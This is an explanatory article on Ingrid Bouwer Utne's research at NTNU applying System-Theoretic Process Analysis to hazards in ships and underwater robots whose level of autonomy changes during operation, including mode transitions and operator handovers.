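# Ingrid Bouwer Utne's systems-theoretic hazard analysis of marine systems with dynamic autonomy

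## What is STPA, and why did Utne's group apply it to ships?

Ingrid Bouwer Utne is a professor of marine technology at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. She studies the risks of ships and underwater vehicles that partly run themselves. According to her NTNU staff page (*Ingrid Bouwer Utne*), Børge Rokseth finished a doctorate under her supervision in 2018 and then became a postdoctoral researcher. Xue Yang and Marilia Ramos were also postdoctoral researchers with her, and Stian Sandøy finished a doctorate in 2020 with Utne as second supervisor.

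In a system with dynamic autonomy, the level of autonomy changes during an operation. A ship may, for instance, cross open water largely on its own and then dock with a person at the controls. To find the hazards in such changes, Yang, Utne and three colleagues adapted System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and published the result in the journal *Ocean Engineering* in 2020. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed STPA to identify, ideally during design, how a system could cause harm.

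### Safety as a problem of control

Most older methods of hazard analysis look for failures. An engineer who draws a fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the engineer takes each component in turn and asks how it can fail and what would follow. In their handbook on STPA, Leveson and Thomas (2018) trace both methods to the practice of splitting a system into parts or events, studying these separately and combining the results. In their example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure and the fragments injure someone. On this view, an engineer prevents the accident by making one of these events less likely or by putting a barrier between two of them.

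This works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same on the test bench as they do in the whole system, and have no feedback loops among them. Calculating probabilities also requires assuming that failures occur at random, which Leveson and Thomas deny for software and people. Older electromechanical machinery came close enough to meeting these conditions, but systems with a lot of software often don't.

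One of their examples comes from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars and nobody could drive them ashore. The ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. The device worked as intended, but its designers had not considered that a car might travel on a ferry. An FMEA of the car would probably have missed this problem, because nothing in the car had failed.

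Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). According to STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, and a broken part is only one possible cause of inadequate control. The model treats safety as a property of the whole system that depends on how the parts interact. If every airline flew whenever and wherever it liked, the airspace would be dangerous even if each aircraft were in perfect order. Air traffic controllers therefore require aircraft to stay a minimum distance apart. This requirement is a safety constraint, a condition the system must meet to avoid a hazard.

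Leveson and Thomas interpret "control" broadly enough to include interlocks, backup equipment, maintenance routines, company culture, insurance and the law. Almost any accident can therefore count as a loss of control after the fact, which makes the model on its own hard to refute. But people can test STPA, the method Leveson built on the model, by checking whether analysts who use it find hazards that others miss.

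### The four steps

In *Case-studies exploring STPA in digitalization and autonomy*, Rokseth illustrates STPA with the example of a ship, using a study published in 2017 with Utne and their NTNU colleague Jan Erik Vinnem. The ship has dynamic positioning, which means it uses its thrusters automatically to hold its position and heading. The thrusters run on electricity, and an operator on the bridge has to make sure there is enough of it.

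The analysts first list losses, which can be anything that stakeholders are unwilling to lose. Here the losses are lives, property, the environment and the ship's mission. Then they list hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Rokseth's two hazards are that the vessel's motion departs from what its operators are trying to achieve and that the thrusters do not have adequate power. Leveson and Thomas warn against writing "engine failure" at this point. That is a possible cause of a hazard, and naming causes so early narrows the search. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. For the second hazard, the constraint is that the ship must make enough power available for the thrust it needs.

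In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. In Rokseth's diagram, the operator can send one relevant command, to activate another power source. These diagrams leave out buttons, cables and radio links because they show functions, not hardware. An arrow means only that a command can pass that way. The analysts consider later whether anyone will obey the command.

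Every controller in the diagram, human or machine, has a process model, which is its internal representation of the state of the thing it controls. The operator needs to know how much power is available, how much the ship will need soon, which sources are running and whether each is working properly. John Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, illustrates the idea with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded as planned, and the vibration made sensors in the footpads send a brief touchdown signal. The computer's process model then indicated that the lander was on the ground when it was still about 40 metres up. The computer shut down the descent engines, as its specification required, and the lander fell and was destroyed even though every component had performed as designed.

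The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. These are commands that, given or withheld in a particular context, lead to a hazard. There are four ways in which this can happen, and Rokseth's ship supplies examples of the first three:

1. The controller does not give a command that safety requires. The operator does not activate another power source when the available power is close to insufficient.
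2. The controller gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances. The operator activates a power source that is not in working order.
3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The operator activates the extra source too late, when the available power is already falling.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long. This applies only to continuous commands. Leveson and Thomas give the case of automatic brakes on an aircraft that let go before it has slowed to taxiing speed.

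Whether a control action is unsafe depends largely on its context. An aircraft should brake after landing but must not brake during a normal take-off, and no engineer would build in a command that was always unsafe. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to record an unsafe control action even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work. STPA is a worst-case method, and at this stage its users do not try to separate likely problems from unlikely ones.

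The last step is to identify loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe control action could come about or how a safe one could fail to take effect. On the ship, the operator might not activate another power source because one of those already running cannot deliver its rated power and the operator does not realise it. A part has degraded in this scenario, but the danger comes from the difference between the real state of the power system and the operator's process model. Rokseth finds nearly the same scenario in a second case, where software starts and stops the generators. The software overestimates the capacity of a generator, perhaps because someone has calibrated a parameter wrongly. STPA treats both people and programs as controllers, and analysts ask the same questions about each, which makes the method very attractive for ships where the two share the work.

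Rokseth complains that analysts get little guidance in this last step. Thomas (2024) has since proposed a formal procedure in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* that sorts scenarios into four classes with fixed wording. The procedure makes the results more rigorous and repeatable but takes longer to teach.

### Four levels of autonomy

How much the machine controls depends on the level of autonomy. Utne uses a four-level scale, which *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, by Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, traces to earlier work at NTNU and to a 2008 publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *NTNU Centre for Autonomous Marine Operations and Systems* (Utne, 2017) describes the levels with examples. These include remotely operated vehicles (ROVs), which are underwater robots connected to their pilots by cable, and autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs),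 which have no cable and follow a programmed mission.

| Level | What the machine does | What the human does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic operation (remote control) | Runs some preprogrammed functions and presents sensor data | Directs and controls all functions | ROV |
| 2. Management by consent | Recommends actions, and performs many functions alone once a human has delegated them | Supplies information or decisions at important points | Dynamic positioning; AUV inspection with a support vessel |
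| 3. Semi-autonomous operation (management by exception) | Acts by itself where response times are too short for a human | Supervises, attends to exceptions, and can override, cancel or redirect within set time limits | Dynamic positioning; energy management; AUV ocean monitoring |
| 4. Highly autonomous operation | Plans and replans its mission in an unstructured environment | May receive progress reports; on a manned vessel, supervises and may intervene | AUV monitoring without a support vessel |

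The scale also applies to manned vessels. In *Risk management of autonomous marine systems and operations* (2017), Utne and two NTNU colleagues, Asgeir Sørensen and Ingrid Schjølberg, apply the notion of autonomy to manned rigs and ships because some of their control functions, such as dynamic positioning, already have an autonomous character. Dynamic positioning appears at two levels in the table, so knowing that a ship has it is not enough to tell what the operator has to do. Utne and her colleagues add that one ship can have functions at different levels at once, that an operator may be able to take manual control of a highly autonomous system, and that the level may change between departure, transit and docking. They also acknowledge that other scales divide the levels differently, depending on the application.

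### From an underwater robot to dynamically positioned ships

STPA appears in Utne's work by 2014, at first as something to build towards. In *Using bond graphs for identifying and analyzing technical and operational hazards*, Utne, Pedersen and Schjølberg addressed oil and gas production moving into the Arctic, and operators who increasingly supervise automation instead of steering by hand. They wrote that these operators make new kinds of error, such as confusion and loss of situation awareness (a grasp of what is going on and what comes next), which analysts can no longer treat as simple random failures. They adopted Leveson's view that hazardous events reflect inadequate control. They also explained that STPA yields no probabilities because an analyst who insisted on them might leave out important causes for which no figures exist.

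Their own contribution was a different technique. A bond graph is a diagram of how energy moves through a machine. Each link in it carries an effort *e* and a flow *f*, for example force and velocity, or voltage and current, and the product of the two is the power:

*P(t) = e(t) · f(t)*

Utne and colleagues drew such a graph for the motor, gearing and thrusters of an ROV and connected it to the commands of the pilot and the control system. An analyst can use this kind of model to simulate a deviation, such as a pilot activating the wrong switch, and follow its effects through the vehicle. They proposed it as an input to STPA, which needs a diagram of functions, and to the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), an older method in which a team goes through a system section by section with guidewords such as "less" and "late". The paper contains no STPA of the ROV. It also describes a slightly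 different version of the method, with a fifth kind of unsafe control action, a command that is given but not followed. Leveson and Thomas later placed that case among the loss scenarios.

Rokseth, Utne and Vinnem (2017) applied STPA in full to ships in *A systems approach to risk analysis of maritime operations*. Dynamic positioning was an obvious candidate because drilling rigs, shuttle tankers, pipe layers and diving support vessels depend on it, and a vessel that drifts off can cause a subsea blowout, a collision or the drowning of divers. The safety rules centre on redundancy. Rokseth, Utne and Vinnem explain in *Deriving Verification Objectives and Scenarios for Maritime Systems* that the International Maritime Organization distinguishes three classes of equipment, and that in the two higher classes no single failure of an active component may cause the vessel to lose its position.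 Most classification societies, the bodies that set technical rules for ships and certify them, require an FMEA to demonstrate this, and sea trials then confirm it.

The 2017 study found this view of safety too narrow because it leaves out errors in the software requirements, unsafe or late decisions by people, and poor coordination between decision makers. Rokseth had presented a comparison of STPA with an industry-standard FMEA, apparently using the same case study, a year before the article came out. In *Verification of Dynamic Positioning Systems*, Rokseth (2016) found that a vessel can lose position without any failure. If the operator activates a power source too late, for example, the thrusters can run short of power even if every generator works. Rokseth also found that an engineer can use an FMEA to check that a design meets its requirements, but not to examine whether those requirements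 are safe. As further evidence, Rokseth and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents with dynamically positioned vessels. A combination of technical and human or operational factors had influenced most of those incidents.

The NTNU researchers still saw a use for the FMEA, unlike Leveson and Thomas, whose handbook states that in all the comparisons made so far STPA found every causal scenario that the traditional methods had found, and many more, at much lower cost. An analyst who accepted this would have little reason to do an FMEA as well. According to a later summary by Rokseth and colleagues, the 2017 study concluded that an FMEA alone is not sufficient and that combining the two methods is the most beneficial. One reason, according to Rokseth's slides, is that although both methods can reveal single failures that lead to accidents, the FMEA is better for going systematically through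 design documents and verifying that the system meets its requirements.

Part of the disagreement seems to be about what an FMEA is for. The handbook compares methods by the scenarios they reveal. According to Rokseth and colleagues, engineers in dynamic positioning use the FMEA less to search for hazards than to check the technical design against the redundancy rules. STPA could reveal more scenarios in every comparison and still be a poor substitute for the FMEA in that check.

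A study of the same type of vessel gives some support to the handbook's position on finding hazards. In an MIT thesis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis applied to an Offshore Supply Vessel*, Abrecht used STPA on a dynamically positioned naval supply ship and found all the component failures that independent traditional analyses had identified. But Leveson supervised the thesis, and it covers only one case. The NTNU conclusion also rests on a single case study, which covered selected parts of a generic vessel. Shipowners don't have to wait for the dispute to be settled, because the classification societies will ask for the FMEA anyway. They only have to decide whether to add an STPA, and the two groups agree on that.

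## Why does a change in the level of autonomy create new hazards?

*Automatic control* (November 1999), a report by the International Marine Contractors Association, a trade body, describes a near miss on the British continental shelf. A support vessel for ROVs was approaching an unmanned platform under automatic control, with the platform set as the destination in its navigation computer. The chief officer began to position the vessel for trials outside the platform's 500-metre safety zone, but forgot to deselect automatic control. The vessel did not respond as expected and entered the zone at between three and six knots. The master, also on the bridge, realised what was wrong, switched to manual control and stopped the vessel, which had come within 10 to 60 metres of the platform.

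The company blamed operator error and a failure to follow the industry's guidelines on waypoints. IMCA mentions no broken equipment. The automatic control was steering toward its set destination, and the officer's commands would presumably have worked if the ship had been in manual control. In STPA terms, the officer's process model had the ship in the wrong mode.

A person who supervises automation needs two process models, one of the ship and one of the automation steering it, and the second has to include the current mode. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) uses the term mode confusion for errors about that mode. She writes that accidents happen most often during transitions between modes, particularly between normal and non-normal ones, and that designers should therefore place stricter constraints on transitions. She gives no count of accidents to support this, and her examples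 come mainly from aviation. In one, the pilot of an Airbus A320 landing at Bangalore selected a lower altitude. Because of the mode the automation was in, the selection also activated a different descent mode, which the pilot had not asked for. In that mode the engines went to idle and the altitude limits already programmed did not apply, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway.

Similar cases occur at sea. Puisa, Bolbot and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing system variability of offshore service operations through systemic hazard analysis*, cite Leveson when they call badly controlled transitions "a classic scenario for accidents". Their example is the supply vessel Vos Stone, which drifted into a wind turbine in 2018, partly because the officers were confused about the modes of thruster control and did not switch smoothly out of dynamic positioning. The equipment can make such confusion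 more likely. In *Some Ergonomic Issues of DP Vessel Controls*, HSE, the British safety regulator, describes a test on a drilling rig's simulator in which the operator's screen did not clearly show that control had passed from dynamic positioning to manual.

### An inspection robot with three modes

Yang, Utne and Thieme (2018), in *A Review of Hazard Identification Techniques for Autonomous Operations in Norwegian Aquaculture*, examined an ROV for inspecting the nets of salmon farms. The vehicle would routinely change modes. Norwegian farms were moving to more exposed sites, and ROVs were increasingly replacing divers there. If the pilot overlooks a hole in the net, or the vehicle tears one, fish escape, which the paper describes as the most severe environmental risk in the industry. A vehicle out of control inside the cage can also frighten and stress the fish.

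Manual control is the first of four levels of autonomy. The pilot steers with a joystick while watching the camera picture and a rough indication of heading and depth, and software converts the pilot's commands into a speed for each thruster. The pilot has to compensate for waves and current and keep the cable from tangling. This was the usual way to operate an inspection ROV in 2018.

At level 2 the vehicle has dynamic positioning, and the pilot sets a depth or enters waypoints. One software module combines the readings of several sensors by weighting and voting, and checks for signals that have failed or frozen. Another module, the observer, estimates position and heading even when some measurements are missing. The controller then compares this estimate with the desired state and calculates the force needed to reach that state. The pilot can take over at any time and command the thrusters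 directly.

Net pen tracking, at level 3, was still under research. The pilot assigns a mission, such as cleaning half of the net wall, and the software plans a path, sets the waypoints, avoids obstacles and replans when conditions change. This is difficult because the net has no fixed shape. In measurements cited in the paper, a current of half a metre per second reduced the volume of a net pen by 20%. The pilot supervises and can intervene by overriding the waypoints, which puts the vehicle into dynamic positioning, or by taking the joystick, which puts it into manual control. Either intervention therefore changes the level of autonomy.

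Yang and colleagues divide situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding it and predicting what comes next. The table shows who or what does each part, according to them, and the main hazards they list.

| Mode | Pilot's workload | Situation awareness | Technical hazards | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | High | The pilot perceives, understands and foresees | Failed thrusters, sensors, camera or cable; flaws in signal processing or thrust allocation | Steering errors; poor handling of the cable; overlooked obstacles; overcorrection when the vehicle responds slowly |
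| Dynamic positioning | Medium | Sensors and software cover perception and understanding; the pilot foresees | All of the above, and flaws in the navigation, reference and control modules or the links between them | Wrong depth, heading or waypoint; misreading the situation; needless interference; taking over too early or too late |
| Net pen tracking | Low | Sensors and software cover all three | All of the above, and flaws in path planning; undetected obstacles; failure to avoid an obstacle or replan; false alarms | Wrong mission or settings; wrong override; failure to notice an emergency, diagnose it or intervene in time |

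Technical hazards accumulate as autonomy increases, since a vehicle that plans its own route still has thrusters that can fail and a cable that can snag. Human errors mostly change in kind. A pilot steering manually may keep giving commands that a lagging vehicle cannot follow, making it swing back and forth. In net pen tracking, the pilot hardly steers but may misjudge whether to step in. To intervene well, the pilot has to regain all three parts of situation awareness at once, probably just when something has gone wrong.

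A wrong override can turn a manageable fault into an accident. IMCA (2020) describes a larger, dynamically positioned vessel that lost a thruster but held its position, as its redundant design was meant to ensure. The operator switched out of automatic control to manoeuvre the vessel out of the 500-metre zone. The vessel then lost position and struck the platform. IMCA judged the decision incorrect and found that the operator did not know well enough how the system should perform after such a failure.

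The hazards in the table are only examples, and several come from studies of AUVs. Those for net pen tracking are also predictions, because the paper could offer only "one possible control structure" for that mode. The paper does not estimate how often any of the hazards would occur.

### Too much work and too little

Yang and colleagues cite research on human performance suggesting that giving a pilot less to do improves alertness only up to a point. Inspecting a net by hand is long and repetitive, and staying vigilant takes hard mental effort. If the task demands more mental resources than the pilot has, little is left for keeping track of the wider situation. Automation relieves the pilot of steering, but a pilot with too little to do gets bored and falls "out of the loop", and may then be unable to diagnose a problem and intervene promptly.

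Operators of dynamically positioned ships have the same difficulty. Hogenboom, Rokseth and colleagues say that operators are less aware partly because the equipment is reliable, and quote a description of the work as "99% boredom and 1% panic". The effect may also build up over a career. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects that people who oversee several ships from shore and seldom need to intervene will lose their skills and their feel for the ship.

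The NTNU scale also calls level 3 "management by exception", and Leveson uses the same phrase in *Engineering a Safer World* for a practice that designers should avoid. She argues that controllers who wait for an alarm cannot pick up early warnings and trends, and that they need to update their process models continuously to anticipate trouble. She also cites experiments in which human controllers did not normally manage by exception. If she is right, part of the hazard at level 3 comes from the role it gives the operator, and better training will not remove that part.

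### What earlier studies had left out

Yang and colleagues searched Scopus for work on underwater vehicles and risk to see whether existing hazard studies covered these problems. They found few studies, most of them about technical failures. Several used fault trees or FMEAs to calculate an AUV's reliability. Another series used fault logs, and expert judgement where data were lacking, to predict whether the vehicle Autosub3 would survive in four different environments. Fault logs are valuable, but they apply to one model of vehicle and are seldom published. The emphasis on technology was odd, because one of the reviewed papers had concluded from experience with AUVs that operational failures such as user errors outnumbered technical ones.

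The review lists only three techniques for hazards in the interaction of people and machines, all from studies by Utne and colleagues. One is the bond graph model of an ROV. Another is a probabilistic network for the loss of an AUV, which includes the level of autonomy as a factor. There may be more such techniques than the review found, because its search required terms such as "risk analysis" or "hazard identification" in the title, abstract or keywords. It would have missed a study of pilot workload that used none of these terms.

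The paper recommends that analysts first examine each mode separately, with its own control architecture and human errors. It suggests STPA for this step because the method starts from a control structure. It also surveys techniques for software and human error, and notes that the three most common ways of identifying human errors leave out the psychology behind them. The second step it recommends is to examine the modes together to find failures that arise from their interaction. For this, it suggests the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variations in several functions can combine into a failure.

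The 1999 near miss shows why the ship's automatic and manual modes need to be analysed together. An analyst who studied either mode alone would have missed the hazard, because the ship sailed correctly to its destination in automatic mode and an officer positioned it under manual control. The 2018 paper did not work out how to analyse the modes together, and the group took up that problem in its 2020 method.

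### Risk also changes within a level

Utne had meanwhile been studying operators at work with Emery Roe of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ingrid Schjølberg. They compared ROV operation at level 1 with dynamic positioning at levels 2 to 3. According to Utne's slides, the research included observations and interviews aboard a subsea intervention vessel in the North Sea in autumn 2016. They published the study as *High reliability management and control operator risks in autonomous marine systems* (2019). Its main finding is that operations pass through several states across two or three levels of autonomy, and that the risks the operator must manage in real time differ significantly from state to state.

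*Adapting High Reliability Management Framework for Enhancing Resilience in Autonomous Ships* (Koo and Utne, 2025) uses a framework developed from research in the control rooms of the California electricity grid. The framework sorts normal operation by how volatile the situation is and how many options the operator has. When conditions change fast and there are many options, the main risk is misjudgement. If the options run out while conditions are still volatile, errors can cascade. In a calm situation, the main risk is complacency when there are many options, and failure to meet the requirements of command and control when there are few.

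A storm can therefore change the operator's main risk even if the level of autonomy stays the same. Utne also linked risk to the level itself. Higher levels may reduce errors of misjudgement, but they bring a risk that complacent operators miss the early signs of a serious deviation. An analyst who knows only the level cannot tell which risk is greater at a given moment.

### Should analysts use levels at all?

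Yang and colleagues (2018) admit that it is hard to make a single, exact scale that fits all three ROV modes, and they treat the modes only as representatives of levels 1, 2 and 3. Others have tried to put more information into the label. A study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA, 2020) used the two-part code "A3-B1" to describe the level of autonomy and control of the ships it assessed.

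Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (maritime autonomous surface ships), reject the scale of autonomy levels altogether. They treat a process as either autonomous or not, depending on whether people can trust the automation to control it without human help under the conditions at hand. An ordinary autopilot is autonomous on an empty sea but only automatic among obstacles, where someone has to keep checking that the course is safe. It becomes autonomous again if it has an anti-collision radar that alerts the operator early enough.

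They express "early enough" as a condition:

*TDL > TMR*

*TDL* is the minimum time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator. *TMR* is the maximum time the operator needs to understand the situation and take control safely. If the condition holds, the operator may do other things; otherwise, the operator has to pay continuous attention or steer. When a person is in control, Rødseth and Wennersberg use four operator control modes from an ISO standard: monitoring, strategic control, tactical control and direct control.

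This leads them to disagree with Leveson about alarms. They think it is unwise to have someone watch a single ship for hours while nothing happens, and would rather the automation alert the operator when needed. Their case depends on knowing *TMR*, for which there is little evidence. They think an operator on shore would very likely need less than a minute, but they base this partly on experiments with car drivers, for whom seven seconds may be enough. For a crew asleep at night, they suggest 20 minutes.

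International rules have moved some way towards their view. According to IACS (2026), the association of classification societies, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) agreed on "Modes of Operation" as a working term in June 2023. The IMO code for autonomous ships has separate sections on modes of operation and on human oversight and control. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, which announced the code's adoption in May 2026, a ship is autonomous if its technology is "designed and verified to control actions without human intervention". The code has been in force since 1 July 2026, but it is not mandatory and addresses cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026), so it does not apply to a robot at a fish farm.

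The objection barely affects the hazards that Yang and colleagues found, because these follow from the control architecture of each mode, and their table would be just as useful without the level numbers. But an analyst who looked only for changes of level would miss some transitions. For example, an ROV's dynamic positioning can hold either a fixed depth or a fixed height above the seabed, and both modes are level 2. A pilot who mistakes the second mode for the first will expect the vehicle to stay at one depth when it is following the seabed up and down.

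The timing condition also casts doubt on one entry in the table, which counts failure to intervene in time as a human error. Suppose the software warns the pilot ten seconds before the vehicle hits the net, but a competent pilot needs thirty seconds to understand the situation. Even a well-trained pilot who is attentive to alarms will then intervene too late. The mistake is the designer's, because the design let the pilot look away.

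## How does the 2020 method find unsafe transitions, and has it been tested?

In 2018 Yang and colleagues suggested using FRAM to examine several modes together. Two years later the group extended STPA to do this. Yang, Utne and colleagues (2020) argued in *A systems-theoretic approach to hazard identification of marine systems with dynamic autonomy* that current risk analysis methods take too little account of dynamic autonomy. Their method looks for unsafe transitions between levels of autonomy as well as the usual unsafe commands. They call the commands that cause such transitions "unsafe transition control actions". They demonstrated the method on an ROV with four operating modes.

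The 2020 paper reports that the analysis makes explicit how responsibilities shift between the operator and the control system. The analyst specifies what each is responsible for in each mode, and how the process models of both have to change for a transition to succeed. The paper also reports that the analysis makes safety constraints more concrete, which helps the people who design the vehicle and write its operating procedures.

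The analysis also identifies triggering events, which cause a vehicle to change mode. This meets a need the group pointed out in 2018. An ROV faces the same environment in every mode, including strong currents, murky water, fish and debris that can get into the thrusters. But how it interacts with that environment depends on the mode, and Yang and colleagues wanted analysts to study these interactions. In manual control, a current makes steering harder, but in net pen tracking it may deform the net so much that the pilot has to take over.

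### A worked handover

The following example uses the fish-farm ROV from the 2018 review and does not come from the 2020 paper. The vehicle is following the net by itself when the pilot switches to manual control and takes the joystick. The hazard is that the vehicle comes too close to the net. The table applies the four kinds of unsafe control action to the switch to manual control.

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Possible loss scenario |
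|---|---|---|
| Not given | The pilot leaves the vehicle in net pen tracking while it heads into a fold in the net | The software has not detected the fold, so no alarm sounds |
| Given in the wrong context | The pilot takes control when the water is too murky to see the net | The pilot reacts to a false alarm without checking the camera picture |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pilot takes control when the vehicle is already too close to stop | The pilot needed time to work out which way the vehicle was facing |
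| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The pilot lets go of the joystick, and the vehicle starts tracking again | Manual control lasts only while the pilot holds the joystick, and the pilot does not know this |

The last row applies only if the pilot has to keep holding the joystick. With a simple switch, the command has no duration, so the row stays empty. The analyst also has to ask how a safe command could fail to take effect, for example if the pilot presses the switch in time but the signal never reaches the vehicle.

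For the handover to succeed, the pilot must know that the vehicle is now in manual control, which way it is facing, how fast it is moving, how far away the net is and where the cable lies. The pilot must also know that the software no longer compensates for the current or steers around obstacles. The software's process model must show that the pilot is in control and that the mission is suspended. Otherwise the software may keep sending commands to the thrusters, or resume the mission without being instructed to.

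The two process models can disagree in two ways. If the pilot thinks the software is steering and the software's model shows the pilot steering, neither is steering, and the current carries the vehicle away. If each side's model shows that side in control, their commands may conflict, or one side's commands may have no effect, as apparently happened to the chief officer in the 1999 near miss. An analyst has to compare the two models to find these errors, because either model would be harmless if the other matched it.

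The example also shows how a constraint becomes more precise. A general version is that the pilot must be able to take over before the vehicle hits the net. Nobody would object to that, but a programmer could do little with it. Suppose that the vehicle approaches the net at speed *v*, that the pilot needs the time *TMR* from the previous section to understand the situation and take control, and that the vehicle then needs a distance *s* to stop. An alarm has to sound while the distance *d* to the net still satisfies

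*d > v · TMR + s*

At 0.2 metres per second, the vehicle travels 6 metres in the 30 seconds the pilot needs, so the alarm must sound more than 6 metres from the net to leave room for stopping. A vehicle that inspects the net from 2 metres away cannot give that much warning. The designer therefore needs a different constraint. For example, when the software can no longer track the net reliably, it must stop the vehicle and hold its position until the pilot has centred the joystick and confirmed manual control. It must then display the new mode and send no thruster commands until the pilot hands control back. The vehicle would in effect pass through dynamic positioning on its way to manual control, so the analyst would have to examine two transitions instead of one.

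### How the work grows

A system with *n* modes has up to *n(n − 1)* transitions, counting each direction separately because switching from tracking to manual control raises different problems from switching back. The three modes of the 2018 review allow 6 transitions, and four modes allow 12. Each transition must be checked for four kinds of unsafe control action, so with four modes an analyst may have up to 48 questions to consider for a single switching command.

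The number falls to 36 if the command is a simple switch, because the questions about duration don't apply. The designer can reduce it further by forbidding some transitions, which may also make the vehicle safer. But if both the pilot and the software can switch modes, the maximum doubles to 96. The answer to any of the questions may also differ between clear and murky water. A system with eight modes would have up to 56 transitions and 224 questions for each controller that can give the command.

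Shipowners may have to list their ships' transitions anyway. Park and Kim (2025) reviewed the draft IMO code for autonomous ships in *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship*. They say the description of how a ship will operate should specify in advance the criteria, procedures and methods for changing its mode of operation. An analyst could start from that list and leave out transitions that the ship cannot make. Park and Kim also applied STPA to ships in a degraded state, in which one system has gone beyond its design limits but the ship can still operate safely. The main risks they found included delayed commands and "information asymmetry" between the ship and the people controlling it from shore.

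### Does ordinary STPA already cover this?

A sceptic could say that none of this requires a new method. Selecting manual control is a control action, and STPA already requires analysts to consider the context of each control action, which includes the current mode. The four kinds of unsafe control action in the table above are the standard ones. Leveson also wrote about mode confusion and called for stricter constraints on transitions nine years before the 2020 paper.

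Ordinary STPA can find some of these hazards. Hasbullah and Theotokatos (2025), in *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions*, applied it to a remotely controlled ship with an operator on shore. They list five unsafe control actions for the operator's manual control command. In one, the operator cannot override the autonomous system because the interface does not allow it, and in another, the operator sends a command at the wrong time because data reach the interface late. But they do not separate taking control from the steering commands that follow, and their table has no entry for giving control back to the ship. They also relied on secondary data, which they say may limit the accuracy of their results.

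The extension should close this kind of gap. It adds little to the theory, but it gives analysts a routine. They have to consider each transition, including the return to automatic control, and state what both process models must contain afterwards. The extension also deals with changes in the control structure during an operation. When the ROV pilot takes the joystick, the pilot replaces the path planner in directing the thrusters, so a diagram of either mode alone would be wrong for part of the operation.

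Leveson and her students have also seen a need for more guidance. In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, including Leveson (2023), tailored STPA to mode confusion between people and automation. Leveson also supervised Kopeikin's MIT thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), which develops a procedure for finding unsafe combinations of commands from several controllers. Analysts look for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority, and an algorithm keeps the number of combinations manageable. The two disagreements in the ROV example would count as a gap and an overlap.

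Kopeikin tried the procedure on crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together and found causal factors that were not in an earlier hazard analysis of the same system. This suggests that specific guidance on shared control is useful. The evidence is not very strong, because analysing almost any system a second time may reveal something new. It also concerns a different extension of STPA from the one developed at NTNU.

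Nobody seems to have made even this kind of comparison for the 2020 method. None of the three results Yang and colleagues report is a count of hazards that ordinary STPA would have missed. Two teams of similar skill would have to analyse the same vehicle, one with the extension and one without, to produce such a count. Until then, the case for the method is that it makes analysts ask questions they might otherwise forget, which seems a good reason to use it if there are few modes.

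### Later studies

No study has yet measured how many hazards the method misses or how many accidents it prevents. The closest to a check against experience is *A systems approach to hazard identification*, in which Kristensen, Dallolio and Utne (2024) analysed an uncrewed surface vehicle that runs on solar power and uses waves for propulsion. They considered changes in the level of autonomy during operation, covered security as well as safety, and extended STPA to show how the vehicle interacts with its external sources of energy. They then compared the results with operational experience from several field campaigns.

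Such a comparison can confirm that some of the listed hazards are real and may reveal others that the analysts overlooked, but it provides little evidence about rare hazards that never occurred during the campaigns. Kristensen and colleagues also made several changes to STPA at once, so their study cannot show how much the attention to transitions contributed. They conclude that it helps to consider the environment and the autonomous functions together, which is close to what the group had asked for in 2018. The vehicle is relatively simple, and they suggest only that larger autonomous ships may share some of its functions.

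*System Theoretic Process Analysis Based Safety On Different Autonomy Levels* (2024), a study from NTNU and the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean, deals more directly with changes of control. NTNU lists it among Børge Rokseth's publications. The study applies STPA to an autonomous ship for short sea routes as it unmoors, leaves the berth and departs from port, and looks for hazards both in operating in a control mode and in switching to it. It compares the modes' unsafe control actions and loss scenarios to learn whether some modes are safer than others in a given phase. This can show where the modes' problems differ, but a mode with more of them is not necessarily more dangerous, because STPA does not estimate how likely each one is.

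In *A novel system-theoretic approach for human-system collaboration safety*, Cheng, Utne and colleagues (2023) added a model of human cognition to STPA to help explain why an operator might take over too late. They applied the resulting method, STPA-Cog, to collisions and groundings of a ship under remote control and under remote supervision, and compared the human and technical causes in the two modes. In a later paper, Cheng and colleagues credit their own earlier work, apparently this study, with identifying 190 possible human errors, including failing to send the command for changing mode correctly or in time. Such detail could help a designer, but the analysts only thought these errors possible and had not seen anyone make them.

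### Testing the takeover itself

Some of the same researchers also approach the problem with concurrent task analysis, which starts from what the human and the machine each have to do for an operation to succeed, whereas STPA starts from what could go wrong. *Human-System Concurrent Task Analysis* (2020) applies the method to partly autonomous ROVs that inspect subsea installations, and discusses how to turn the results into operating procedures. The analyst divides the operator's and the machine's tasks into separate hierarchies until each task involves only gathering information, making a decision or acting, and marks where one side's task depends on the other's. A possible error is then a task that the operator or machine fails to do, or does badly or late.

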